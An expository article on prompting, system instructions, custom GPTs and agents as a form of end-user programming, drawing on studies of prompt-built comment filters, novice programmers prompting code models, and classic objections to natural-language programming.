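# Prompting and natural-language configuration of AI assistants and agents as end-user programming

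## Prompts, custom assistants and agents as programs written by their users

A language model is a computer program that continues a text by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models that have been trained further to follow instructions in ordinary language. People who have never written code can therefore change what these assistants do, and millions now try. They write instructions for themselves, for colleagues or for customers, and rewrite them when the results disappoint. Researchers who study how people use computers call this end-user programming, a term they used long before language models existed for programming that people do for their own purposes and not as a profession.

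### What users configure

A prompt is text that a person gives a language model to get some behaviour from it. "Summarise this letter in three sentences", with the letter pasted underneath, is a prompt. The person sees the result at once and asks again if it is poor.

System instructions are a prompt that someone writes once and the software places before every conversation, usually out of sight of the person chatting. A custom assistant is a general model with system instructions for one purpose, sometimes with files or tools as well, and often for other people to use. OpenAI calls its version a GPT. Its guidance for builders lists the parts: instructions on functions, tone and behaviours to avoid; sample prompts that greet the user; uploaded documents such as company policies; capabilities such as web search; and actions, through which the assistant can fetch or change data in other services.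 OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* said that anyone could build one without coding, and *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than three million existed by January 2024. By August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, people with personal accounts could still use and edit existing GPTs, but creating new ones required a business or education account.

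An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail or editing files, over several steps. Its user may give it a standing instruction, such as "File invoices as they come in, decline meetings before ten, and tell me about anything urgent," to govern its actions in situations the user has not yet seen. Someone chatting with an assistant reads each reply before acting on it, but an agent following a standing instruction may decline a meeting before anyone reads the message it sends.

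### One set of instructions at work

Suppose a mathematics teacher who does not program writes these system instructions for her thirteen-year-old pupils:

> You help pupils with algebra homework. Never give the answer. Ask one question at a time. Keep each reply under 60 words. If a pupil brings up anything other than maths, steer them back to the exercise.

Each time a pupil sends a message, the software joins the teacher's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, in that order, into one text, and the model generates a continuation. If a pupil types 3x + 5 = 26 and asks for x, the reply will probably be a question about what she could subtract from both sides, as the teacher intended.

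Next the pupil asks whether x is 7. It is, but the instructions don't make clear whether confirming it counts as giving the answer. The model may confirm it or tell her to check by substituting 7 into the equation, and either reply fits the instructions. Then the pupil writes that she can't concentrate because her parents are splitting up. The last instruction covers this message exactly, but following it produces a reply that would embarrass the teacher. The model may follow the instruction literally, or its training may lead to a kinder reply that breaks it. Either way, the teacher is not there and will find out later, if at all.

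### In what sense this is programming

In *First Steps in Programming*, Blackwell argued that writing professional code and setting a video recorder both involve specifying behaviour for a later time, or for a whole class of situations the person can't currently see, rather than acting on something in front of them. One of his examples is the keyboard macro, a recorded series of keystrokes. Someone typing can reach the end of a line by pressing the right arrow repeatedly, but replaying those keystrokes on a longer line leaves the cursor short of the end. Whoever records the macro has to foresee other lines and press the "end of line" key instead. The teacher's rule about straying from maths went wrong in much the same way, because she wrote it with idle chatter in mind and it was applied to something else. Blackwell also counted speaking to a computer as programming, though with an impoverished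 notation.

*The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, a survey by Ko, Abraham and colleagues, defines a program as "a collection of specifications that may take variable inputs" and that a computing device can execute or interpret. This definition doesn't depend on the language of the text or on how hard it was to write. Liang and colleagues apply it to prompts, counting a prompt as a program if it accepts variable inputs and a model interprets it inside a piece of software. This includes GPTs, chatbots and tool-using agents, but excludes a single conversation in which someone asks ChatGPT about one error message. The homework helper is therefore a program, but the request to summarise a letter is not. A prompt that somebody keeps in a notes file and pastes above a new report every Friday is a borderline case.

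A manager who briefs a new employee also sets conduct for situations nobody has seen, and no one calls that programming. This has some force as an objection to calling prompting programming, but a brief works because the employee supplies much that the manager left out, including knowledge of the firm, a sense of what would be embarrassing, and the habit of asking when in doubt. How much of this a language model supplies is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about prompting depends on the answer.

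### How a prompt differs from code

A computer rejects code that breaks the fixed grammar of its programming language. Prompts have no such grammar, so any text will run, even if it is ambiguous or contradicts itself, and the output will usually be fluent. People who write prompts therefore don't get syntax errors, the kind of warning that takes programmers the least effort to get.

Outputs also vary between runs. The software usually picks each next piece of text partly at random from the likely continuations, so the same instructions and message can produce a good hint one time and the full solution the next. Concluding from one or a few trials that an instruction works in general, or that it cannot work, is therefore overgeneralization.

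The model is the interpreter that turns a prompt into behaviour. Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, all able to program, and found that small details of wording mattered and that each model had its own qualities and capabilities. Wording that suits one model may not suit the next, and a prompt's author rarely controls which model runs it. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models from ChatGPT. Assistants that users had adjusted to GPT-4o there have since had to run on a different model, even if their instructions stayed the same. A change to the prompt or the model can cause what programmers call a regression, in which an old fault returns or a behaviour that worked is lost.

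Some of the developers had written dozens of prompts, each through many revisions, and still struggled to predict what a model would do with a given text or to tell which part of a prompt had caused a fault. These findings come from interviews, so they rest on what people recalled of their own work, but they suggest that inexperience does not explain every failed prompt.

### What end-user programming research already knew

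End-user programmers have long outnumbered professionals. Ko and colleagues cite a projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work, many of them writing formulas. Mistakes in spreadsheet formulas can be expensive. One cost a Texas oil firm millions of dollars in an acquisition.

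In that survey, whether someone is an end-user programmer depends on their intent, so a professional developer who writes a quick script for her own use counts, while a novice who designs a web page for a client does not. Intent is a matter of degree and can change. A teacher may start by writing instructions to plan her own lessons, but once thirty pupils use her homework helper, she has to think about their needs too. Intent is separate from skill, including skill at prompting. "Non-expert" here means someone without experience of designing prompts, and some non-experts program very well.

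Ko, Myers and Aung (2004) studied beginning programmers learning Visual Basic.NET, a language for building programs with windows and buttons, in *Six Learning Barriers in End-User Programming Systems*. Ko later described the procedure in *Barriers to Successful End-User Programming*. Over thirty students could consult teaching assistants about any problem they felt unable to overcome, and the assistants wrote down the problem and what the student had tried. Every case fit one of six kinds of barrier. The right-hand column below applies them to the homework helper.

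| Barrier | When writing code | When writing the homework helper |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Solving a problem that takes training, such as sorting | Working out what makes a hint useful without giving the solution away |
| Selection | Finding the code that produces a behaviour, such as tracking time | Knowing whether a rule, a sample dialogue or an uploaded file will produce better hints |
| Use | Learning how to operate that code, such as starting and stopping a timer | Writing the sample dialogue so that the model copies its method and not its numbers |
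| Coordination | Learning how parts communicate, such as sending data between forms | Getting the assistant to consult the uploaded textbook before it replies |
| Understanding | Forming a hypothesis about why the program behaved as it did | Guessing why the helper withheld an answer on Monday and gave one away on Tuesday |
| Information | Gathering evidence to test that hypothesis | Finding out which sentence made the difference, when the screen shows only the reply |

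Users who can ask for what they want in plain language may still face the selection barrier. Ko's lecture slides, *Programming Languages Are User Interfaces*, credited an early system that guessed programs from natural-language keywords with removing it, but recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (Ziegler, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 18 people who work with maps, half of them near-novice programmers, could edit a map either through buttons and sliders or by typing requests to a model. They made only 6.14% of their edits by typing, mostly for repetitive changes or when they could not find the right control. With buttons on the screen, they had to recognise the control they needed, whereas to type a request they had to recall how to describe the edit. The participants were producing code for maps, so the 6.14% figure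 doesn't apply to configuring an assistant, but people who write system instructions probably face the same problem of recall because they also start with a blank box.

The understanding and information barriers seem worse with prompts than with code. Ko had helped build the Whyline, a tool for Alice, a teaching environment for building 3D worlds. Users could pick something their program had done and ask why, and the tool showed the chain of events that led to it. In a user study, it cut debugging time by a factor of eight. Users of a chat assistant have no comparable trace. They can ask the model why it replied as it did, but the explanation is more generated text and need not match what produced the reply.

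The evidence for the six barriers is also limited because the teaching assistants recorded only problems that students knew they had. A student can easily see that a form will not open, but someone who writes a homework helper may not realise she is stuck, because even its poor hints are in good English.

According to Ko and colleagues, professional programmers make their requirements explicit, test cautiously and debug systematically, while end-user programmers leave requirements implicit, test overconfidently and debug opportunistically, trying whatever fix occurs to them. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) found much the same habits among people building chatbots from prompts.

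The survey attributes these contrasts mainly to differences in priorities, and only perhaps to inexperience. The teacher wants her pupils to learn algebra, and testing takes time away from that. A course in prompting would help with inexperience but do little about a lack of time. The developers whom Liang and colleagues interviewed also worked fast and unsystematically, so the medium may be partly responsible.

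### Three ways for an instruction to fail

A requirement is one condition that the assistant's behaviour should meet, and the specification is the set of requirements the user has actually stated to the system. When an assistant does something unwelcome, the cause may lie in any of three places.

The user may not have decided what she wants. The teacher, for example, had never considered whether confirming a correct answer counts as giving it away, and rewording the prompt won't help until she decides.

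A user may have decided what she wants without saying so in the prompt. This is underspecification, which means leaving out requirements that matter, so that several conflicting behaviours all fit the prompt. For example, OpenAI's troubleshooting advice covers GPTs that print web links as unclickable plain text. OpenAI tells builders to add an instruction on how to format links. Presumably every builder wanted working links, but some didn't think to say so.

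The model may also fail to follow an instruction that the user did write. For example, the instructions set a limit of 60 words, but a reply runs to 110. The specification is fine in this case, and the remedy is to reword the instruction, use a different model or add a check outside the model.

A rough test separates the cases. The user compares two different replies and says which she prefers. If she can't, she has not decided what she wants. If she can, a stranger reads the prompt and says which reply it calls for. If the stranger can't tell, the prompt does not express her preference. If the stranger can tell and the model still gets it wrong, the model is at fault. Real cases are messier, because people often discover what they want by seeing what they get. Ko and colleagues describe requirements in end-user programming that become clear only while the person is building, and the developers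 in the interviews revised theirs as they found out what a model could do. All three failures also look the same on the screen. A user who blames the model when she has not decided what she wants will keep rewording a sentence that isn't causing the problem.

### The question and four answers to it

There are four views, some of them compatible, on what determines whether people without training in programming or AI get the behaviour they want when they configure these systems in their own words. The first is that plain language makes tailoring easier, because people who know the task can describe it without learning a notation. The second is that specifying what one wants was always the hard part, and plain language hides this difficulty because the system accepts any sentence, however much is missing. The third, more optimistic view is that the difficulty is temporary, because better models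 will infer what users leave unsaid. The fourth is that the same person with the same model will do well or badly depending on what she has learned about writing and testing instructions, and on what her software lets her see.

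## The case that plain language makes AI easier to tailor

Shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of the company and former director of AI at Tesla, posted that "English is the hot new programming language." The post caused a stir, according to Communications of the ACM, and Karpathy argued for the idea in a June 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*. His example was sorting texts by the opinion they express. A programmer can write code to do this, someone with enough examples can train a neural network (a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of written steps), and anyone can describe the task to a language model in English. He counts that description as a program, much as Liang and colleagues do, and concludes that "suddenly everyone is a programmer because everyone speaks natural language".

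Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the same case at London Tech Week that month. The Hans India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reports him saying that the new programming language "is called human", and that everybody knows human while very few people know Python. Digital Watch's *Nvidia’s Huang* reports that he also called AI "the great equaliser". Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so it gains from every new user. Karpathy extended the idea to agents in later remarks, quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. He said that installing a certain program no longer takes a script, because the user can paste a block of text to an agent, which reads the machine's set-up and works out the rest.

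These statements mix two activities, asking a model to write code and configuring the model itself. Shibu (2025), in *Nvidia's CEO Says It No Longer Matters If You Never Learned to*, reports Huang's remarks as being about code, and Karpathy's talk discusses at length "vibe coding", or building software by telling a chatbot what the software should do. Vibe coding produces ordinary code, which usually behaves the same way each time it runs. The homework helper's instructions stay in English, and a model interprets them again for every message. A child's success in making a working game by vibe coding is therefore weak evidence that a teacher can configure a homework helper.

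There is still a serious argument for configuring assistants in plain language. The teacher has no notation to learn. Her instruction about "anything other than maths" covers football, birthdays and thousands of other subjects that she would otherwise have to list, because the model has learned a usable concept of maths from its training text. She can have a version to try within minutes, so she loses little time on a bad idea. Even an imperfect model can help her, because naming a concept is usually quicker than defining it, and most people can name far more concepts than they can define.

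Karpathy works more cautiously than his slogan suggests. He said in the same talk that if a prompt is vague, the output will probably fail when the user checks it and the user keeps having to try again, so it is worth spending longer making the request concrete. He doesn't think asking ChatGPT to teach you physics works. He would rather have one application help a teacher produce a course that people can inspect, and another take students through it.

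Staff at Google reported many of the same gains before ChatGPT existed. In *PromptMaker*, Jiang, Olson and colleagues (2022) studied eleven Google employees who were trying out product ideas by prompting a language model. Eight were designers and other staff in a three-week sprint in 2021, and three were front-end engineers, who could program. Designers had previously needed an engineer to get an idea running. With prompting, one sketched a working version in 20 minutes, and another put the gain at "maybe four times as fast". These are impressions from employees of the company that made the tool, and nobody timed the work. Participants also had difficulties. One found that a prompt starting "The sentence that uses the word" produced good example sentences, while the plainer request to use the word in a sentence did not. Training models to follow instructions has probably made that failure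 rarer. Participants also could not tell which of their changes had made a difference, or whether a prompt was improving at all, and Liang and colleagues later heard similar complaints from developers.

### One filter built in three ways

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether prompting beats the alternatives by having the same people do the same job with each method. The methods were close to Karpathy's three ways of sorting texts. The researchers recruited 37 people with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates, through non-computing departments at two American universities. Few were keen users of AI, and 23 used generative AI every few months at most.

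Each participant imagined being a YouTube creator whose videos on gun control had gone viral, and built a filter to remove the comments they personally did not want. The comments were real and came from three videos by The Young Turks, a left-leaning news show. Participants first marked 100 comments "keep" or "remove", and these marks were treated as the correct answers for that person's filter. On average, they marked 35 for removal, but they often disagreed about which ones. For half the comments, no more than 75% of participants agreed with the majority. One filter could not have suited everyone, so the task was a fair test of tailoring.

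Participants then built a filter with each of three systems, in random order. For each system, they had a short tutorial and 15 minutes to work.

With the labelling system, they marked more comments "keep" or "remove", and a learning algorithm inferred a pattern from the marks. To get more information from each mark, the software kept picking comments that the current filter could not classify with confidence.

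The rule system removed any comment that contained phrases the participant had listed. A rule could require a phrase from each of two lists, for example an insult and the name of a political party, and could exempt comments that contained a phrase from a third. The software suggested similar phrases and caught variant spellings such as "coooool".

Participants using the prompting system described, in their own words, each kind of comment they wanted removed. They could add examples of comments to remove or keep, and press a button to have a language model reword the description. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 then checked the comments against each description separately, and the screen showed which description led to each comment's removal.

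The software saved each filter every 30 seconds, which let the researchers score its progress against the participant's answer key. The reported times exclude time spent waiting for the computer. The prompting system also gave its users more help than a blank text box would, including templates and the rewording button, so someone who types instructions into an ordinary chat assistant might do worse.

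### Precision, recall and F1

A filter can remove comments that its owner wanted to keep, or miss comments that its owner wanted removed. Precision is the share of removed comments that the owner wanted removed, and recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is low if either of them is low. Accuracy is the share of all comments that the filter kept or removed as its owner wanted.

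The following table compares two invented filters on 100 comments, 35 of them unwanted. The numbers are roughly based on the gap that Wang and colleagues found between rules and prompts.

| | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Comments removed | 26 | 42 |
| Unwanted comments among them | 16 | 24 |
| Precision | 62% | 57% |
| Recall | 46% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 71% | 71% |

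The broad filter catches eight more unwanted comments than the narrow one but also deletes eight more that its owner would have kept, so accuracy stays the same while F1 rises by about 0.10. Wang and colleagues preferred F1 because people wanted to keep most of the comments, and on such a set accuracy can give a useless filter a high score. A filter that removed nothing would be 65% accurate. But F1 can also overrate a useless filter. One that deleted all 100 comments would score 0.52, the same as the narrow filter in the table.

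### Prompting won, through recall

These are the average differences between the systems after 15 minutes. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, which here means that chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus rules | 0.001 | −0.023 | 0.232* | 0.105* |
| Prompts minus labels | −0.003 | 0.074 | 0.205* | 0.141* |
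| Rules minus labels | −0.004 | 0.097* | −0.027 | 0.036 |

People who could not program built comment filters with higher F1 scores by describing what they wanted than by listing phrases (rules) or marking examples (labels). On average, prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes, and at that point their F1 was more than 0.15 higher than that of either rules or labels. Participants looked at an average of 53 comments while building a filter from prompts, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for labels. This matters when the comments are abusive, because people who build a filter to avoid insults want to read as few as possible while building it.

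Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why recall was higher. One participant explained that to block a thousand unwanted words, a rule would have to list them all, whereas the model could generalise from ten. Another could easily list profanities but did not know which words would identify violence. A third tried to write a rule against personal attacks on organisations, using one list of phrases for attacks and another for organisations. The rule fired whenever a comment contained phrases from both lists, even if the attack was on someone else. In a prompt, a user can specify in a few ordinary words that the attack must be on an organisation. These accounts match what advocates would predict, and they come from people with no stake in selling AI.

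But accuracy was nearly the same for all three systems. If prompts caught more unwanted comments at equal accuracy, they must also have deleted more comments that people wanted to keep. Based on the averages, in a typical set with 35 unwanted comments, prompts caught about eight more unwanted comments and deleted about eight more wanted ones, as in the invented example. This estimate is rough because the margin of error on accuracy is about four comments in either direction.

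Whether the trade is a good one depends on the person. One participant worried about ending up in an echo chamber and wanted to know what even "really crazy people" were saying. Wrongly deleting a comment was the worse mistake for this person, so prompting may have been no improvement on rules. Another participant thought that seeing unwanted content was far worse than missing a post, since there would always be more posts, and for them prompting was clearly the best of the three methods.

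### Refining the prompts

After the quick start, the prompts largely stopped improving. Their recall levelled off after about ten minutes. Their precision rose slightly in the first two minutes, fell slightly and then stayed flat. Participants made fewer changes to their prompts as the session went on, while in the other two conditions they kept adding phrases and labels. The prompts' lead over rules on F1 shrank from 0.155 at five minutes to 0.133 at ten and 0.105 at fifteen. These shifts are within the margin of error, but recall with rules was still rising when the session ended, so a longer session might have narrowed the gap further. More time might also have narrowed the gap with labels, which a person could supply for weeks while reading comments anyway.

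Precision stayed flat partly because people tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment and seldom narrowed the descriptions they already had. They found narrowing harder, and those who tried it often got stuck. One person wanted to allow mild insults such as "fool" while blocking harmful attacks, but could not get the model to distinguish between them. Another could not separate real threats from comments that merely contained "shoot" or "kill", which was a serious problem in a discussion about guns.

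Some of the errors baffled people. A prompt against harmful descriptions removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and the person who wrote the prompt had no idea why. One participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the filter still let that comment through. When a rule removed a comment, the screen showed which phrase had triggered the removal, but when a prompt removed one, it showed only which description had done so, and the user had to guess which words were responsible for the removal. The researchers chose not to ask the model to explain its decisions because its explanations can be wrong.

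Participants then used the other two methods within their prompts. Several wrote rules as prompts, such as an instruction to remove texts that call people "stupid, dumb, idiots" and a dozen similar words. They hoped the model would catch misspellings of those words without also removing other kinds of rudeness. Many pasted in comments as examples, which amounts to labelling, and four people included more than five. This may mean that plain language didn't work for them. More charitably, it may show that plain language is flexible enough to include a word list or a set of examples when a description isn't enough, whereas the rule system could not take descriptions. Either way, everyday description alone did not give people the filter they wanted.

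Some of these problems had causes other than plain language. One participant asked for irrelevant comments to be removed, but the model had no information about the video, so no wording could have worked. The researchers also chose speed over quality by running the model only once on each batch of ten comments, because taking the majority result of several passes often took more than five minutes. They used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and a current model would probably make fewer of the baffling errors. It is less clear that a newer model would help the person who could not say where a mild insult ends and a harmful one begins.

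The participants' ratings are perhaps the hardest result to reconcile with the view that plain language is easier. They did not rate prompting as significantly easier to use than the other systems, or as better at meeting their needs. They found prompts and rules more mentally demanding and more frustrating than labels, and prompts about as hard to correct as rules. Their rankings of the three systems for use in real life showed no significant preference between any two. With 37 participants, the study could have missed a modest preference, but it would probably have detected the large preference for prompting that people who call English the new programming language would surely have expected.

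### When labels or rules suited people better

The interviews and written comments suggest that the best method depended on how well people knew what they wanted and how broad that was.

Labels suited people who could recognise an unwanted comment but could not say what made it unwanted. To write a prompt or a rule, they first had to turn a reaction into a general description. One such participant would "trust the algorithm finding trends" more than their own summary of them. Another pointed out that tastes change without people noticing, while a written instruction keeps enforcing the old ones. Labelling frustrated people who already had a clear criterion. One asked why they should make fifty small decisions when they could write a single sentence. Another wanted to remove calls for violence but could not find enough of them to label. Labels also don't show what the algorithm has learned.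 If all the comments a person removes happen to mention Texas, the filter might learn to remove any comment that mentions Texas.

Rules worked best for a particular topic or event. One participant would use them after distressing news, such as a bombing, because a short list of words would be enough to filter it out. A prompt on the same subject might also remove comments about similar things. People could also see what went into a rule. One participant preferred rules for that reason, despite granting that prompts were "better at catching things." Wang and colleagues add that someone who moderates for a whole community has to justify each removal, which is easier with a rule than with a prompt.

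Prompts worked best when a preference was both clear and general, as with hate speech or violence. Many of the preferences people have for an assistant are probably of this kind, and for these, plain language deserves its reputation for making AI easier to tailor. But the evidence for this pattern is what participants said after a couple of hours with unfamiliar tools. The researchers did not test it by varying how clear or general the preferences were. The participants were also mostly students, working in English on comments about American politics.

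Filtering is also a narrow form of tailoring. The filter has two possible outputs for each comment, and each participant had already labeled a hundred comments with the right one. The mathematics teacher has no such labels, and a hint can go wrong in far more ways than a filtering decision can, so her instructions may be harder to refine than theirs. But she could hardly write them as a list of phrases, so the advantage of plain language over rules may be larger than 0.105 in her case. Wang and colleagues propose hybrid tools, such as one in which people label a few comments and a model suggests a prompt that fits the labels.

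### How many custom assistants people have made

Advocates can also point to the number of people who have tried. OpenAI reported three million GPTs by January 2024, though outsiders could never find most of them. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared eight independent directories in March 2024 and found totals from 10,000 to 798,000. It suggests that private GPTs, which don't appear in searches, may explain the gap between the largest directory and OpenAI's count. The directories' own totals were also unreliable; one advertised 507,000 GPTs but listed 323,000.

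Most public GPTs had hardly any users. *GPTZoo* (Hou and Wang, 2024) collected 730,420 GPTs by May 2024, after removing duplicates, and 414,720 of them had no recorded chats. *GPTs Window Shopping* (Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar, 2024) examined about 334,000 from the first months and found that only 28.5% had drawn more than ten conversations, while a handful at the top of each category drew about a third of all conversations. These GPTs came from some 131,000 authors, ten of whom had published more than a thousand each, so the number of GPTs overstates the number of people who made them.

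The empty GPTs do not show that plain language failed, since phone app stores are also full of unused apps, and those were written in code. A GPT made for private use may also work very well and never appear in such a count. The public figures do show how easy it was to begin, since over a hundred thousand people had published a GPT within about ten weeks of the launch. Connecting a GPT to outside services seems to have been harder. Only about 3% of the GPTs that Zhao and colleagues examined used actions to do this, although seven of the twelve most used GPTs did. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the technical work involved put people off.

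OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) gives more recent figures, which cover companies. Weekly users of custom GPTs and Projects, a related feature that also holds a user's instructions and files, rose about nineteenfold during 2025. Roughly 20% of messages from enterprise customers went through one or the other, and the Spanish bank BBVA regularly used more than 4,000 GPTs. OpenAI gave no starting number for the nineteenfold rise, and some of it may reflect new customers, because enterprise seats grew about ninefold over a year. Even so, a fifth of messages is a large share for optional features, which suggests that employees find them useful.

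But most of the people in these figures may never have configured anything. An employee who opens a colleague's GPT every morning counts as a weekly user even if she couldn't have written its instructions. The totals also don't measure whether the GPT behaves as the colleague intended. Finding that out requires closer study of particular assistants, such as the chatbots that educators have built for their students.

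## The case that plain language hides the difficulty of specifying

An employee who writes a GPT for her colleagues has to decide what it should do in each situation that will come up, and then put those decisions into words. Plain language makes the wording easier, but critics of natural-language programming argue that deciding was always the harder part and that plain language doesn't help with it. They also argue that plain language removes the signs that would have shown her she hadn't finished.

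The teacher's rule "Never give the answer" shows how this could happen. Suppose a programmer wrote the homework helper in ordinary code that compares the pupil's guess with the answer and returns a prewritten hint if the guess is wrong. If he forgot to handle right guesses, a pupil who typed the right answer would get a blank reply or an error message. He would discover the gap the first time he tested a right guess, and would then have to decide on a reply. The teacher's instructions have the same gap, but the model fills it with a friendly sentence, and nothing on her screen shows that she never chose a reply.

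### Dijkstra's objection

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, made this argument decades before language models existed. In 1963 H.J. Gawlik described MIRFAC, a system that let people state problems in plain English and standard mathematical notation. Gawlik wanted people who understood a problem but couldn't program to be able to check how it was stated. Dijkstra replied in a letter, *Some Comments on the Aims of MIRFAC*, that such a person could check the statement but would not find the errors. He argued that conversation trains people to work out what others mean and "not to notice the nonsense", so the checker would probably be satisfied once he recognised his problem in the text.

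Dijkstra returned to the subject in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a note in the book *Program Construction* (1979). He wrote that programming languages had improved partly because many silly mistakes now produced an error message instead of a wrong answer. A formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, which exclude a lot of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. He thought that what people call the naturalness of ordinary language is the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also doubted that giving the machine more of the work would leave less for the person, since changing how the two communicate can add work on both sides.

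He argued from history that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that the symbols of Vieta, Descartes and others later let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius. The parallel is weak for the homework helper, because nobody has a symbolism for a hint that helps without giving the solution away. He also had a "gut feeling" that machines programmed in native tongues would be as hard to make as to use. They were hard to make, but they now exist. Even at the time, Biermann and Ballard answered critics of the idea in *Toward Natural Language Computation* (1980) with a working system that accepted a limited amount of programming in English. They wrote that careful design could overcome some of the criticisms and that others "may be simply wrong".

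A bigger problem for Dijkstra's argument is that it assumes a machine that follows its instructions literally. In the letter about MIRFAC, he contrasted this machine with a human servant, whose master can give sloppy and incomplete orders because the servant does what the master meant. He added that there is a real risk of the servant doing something completely unintended. A language model is much closer to the servant. It handles vague instructions far better than anything Dijkstra was criticising, but it carries the same risk. His point about the checker may even apply twice, because the author and the model can each find a different plausible meaning in the same incomplete sentence.

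### Early experiments with written procedures

Researchers were already collecting evidence on how people describe procedures when they have no notation to learn. Miller and Becker report in *Programming in Natural English* that college students typed detailed English instructions for six file-handling problems that a programmer could reasonably have solved with code. In *Natural language programming*, Miller (1981) analysed such texts for correctness, wording and references to context, and compared them with formal programming languages.

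Miller had expected that getting a computer to interpret these texts would be difficult, but he had underestimated how difficult. He named three main obstacles. The first was style, because people's natural way of specifying a procedure looked nothing like a program. The second was meaning, because the right reading of a word or sentence depended heavily on what came before it. The third was world knowledge. People rely on shared experience when they explain procedures to each other, and Miller suspected that they did so far more than his data showed.

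Language models have largely removed the obstacle of style. They are good at working out what a word means from its context, and they have a great deal of general knowledge. But a clerk asked to "list the staff who are due to retire this year" also knows that the firm changed its retirement age in March and that the director doesn't want his own name on the list. No model can learn these facts from general text. Someone has to notice that the model lacks them, then state them or provide the relevant files.

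### The gulf of envisioning

Interface designers have long used two terms from Donald Norman, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A user faces a gulf of execution when she can't work out how to do what she wants, and a gulf of evaluation when she can't interpret what the system has done. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue that prompting adds a gulf of envisioning, the distance between what someone first has in mind and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. In Norman's account, a person has a goal, forms an intention and then looks for actions that will carry it out. Designers mostly took the intention for granted, because someone who clicks "Bold" presumably wants bold type. A chat assistant has no such buttons, so the user acts by stating her intention, and a half-formed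 intention makes a poor prompt.

Their example is a toast for a friend's retirement. "Write a toast for Taylor" will produce a toast, but probably a generic one. To get a better one, the user has to think about how long she wants to speak, whether to be funny, and whether to mention golf, all of which she would have worked out while writing the toast herself.

Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf into three gaps:

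- The capability gap is not knowing what to ask of the model, or how the task should be done. Someone who wants two pages cut to one may not know which points matter most. People also know some procedures too well to describe them. They leave steps out when they explain how to make a sandwich, because they don't have the bread in front of them to remind them.
- The instruction gap is not knowing how to phrase the request so that the model produces what the user has in mind.
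- The intentionality gap is not knowing what a good output would be. Someone who has given only a goal has nothing to compare the result with, and will struggle to say whether the model could do better.

The teacher could have all three. She may not know whether the model can tell a hint from a solution, which words will keep its questions short, or whether a good helper would confirm that x is 7.

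The framework also explains why sensible people write vague prompts. Working out what one wants is tiring, while writing a vague prompt takes almost no effort and the result is often good enough. This is reasonable for a toast, which the user will read before she gives it, but less reasonable for system instructions, because other people will use the assistant when its author isn't there to check its output.

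Subramonyam and colleagues built the framework from cognitive science and an analysis of existing tools, so it doesn't show how often each gap makes a prompt fail. In 2026, *Reflections and New Directions* still treats the gulf as a core design problem and predicts that narrowing it will take both better interfaces and models that understand users better.

### Beginning programmers who prompted for code

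In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) measured how hard it is to describe a known behaviour in words. They recruited 120 students at three American institutions who had passed only one programming course, an introductory one. Because these students could program a little, they were probably better prepared for the task than most people who configure an assistant.

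Each student worked on eight of 48 problems, all at the level of that course. The screen showed the name of a small program and a few examples of what it should return for given inputs. The student described the program in English, and Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021, wrote the code. The software ran the code on the examples and showed which failed. The student could then edit the description or move on.

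In this design, the examples determined what the program should do and the software judged whether the code was right, so the students didn't have to do either. They still had to spot the pattern in the examples, and about a tenth mentioned trouble understanding a problem. Nguyen and colleagues accepted this difficulty because students who see a task described in words tend to copy the words. The researchers also confirmed beforehand that at least one English description of each problem worked.

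Only 24% of attempts produced working code. Students eventually solved 57% of the problems, ranging from 33% of those about sorting to 74% of those about handling text. Lack of effort does not explain the failures. One student solved a problem on the 32nd attempt, and another gave up after 26. Practice also brought no visible improvement, since students who saw a problem at the end of the session did no better on it than those who saw it at the start. However, this comparison involved only five students in each group per problem.

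The model caused some of the failures. Resubmitting the same prompt could produce a different program, and 72 of the students changed a prompt and got the same wrong code. A current model would do better on such small tasks. The study also didn't have anyone write the programs by hand, so it doesn't show that describing them in English is harder than coding them.

The software reported every failure, so these students could not overlook a gap as the teacher might. They still left 43% of the problems unsolved, so pointing out a gap does not ensure that people will close it. The students never had to decide what they wanted, so the study also can't show how people cope with that task, which Dijkstra's successors regard as the main difficulty.

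### Missing information or missing vocabulary

Many of the students thought their wording was the problem. When asked how the system worked, 46 of them described it as searching for keywords, and some began adding programming terms to their prompts. If wording was the problem, a glossary might have fixed much of it.

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,749 prompts that 80 students had written in the same experiment. They marked every reference to a set of common programming concepts and swapped the students' terms for others, one concept at a time, leaving the rest of each prompt unchanged. Two newer models, both versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, wrote code from the original and altered prompts. Replacing a loose term with the standard one did not reliably improve the results. Some swaps from a standard term to a loose one made them worse, especially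 when the loose term means something else to a programmer. In Python, for example, a set is a different type from a list, and printing a result is different from returning it.

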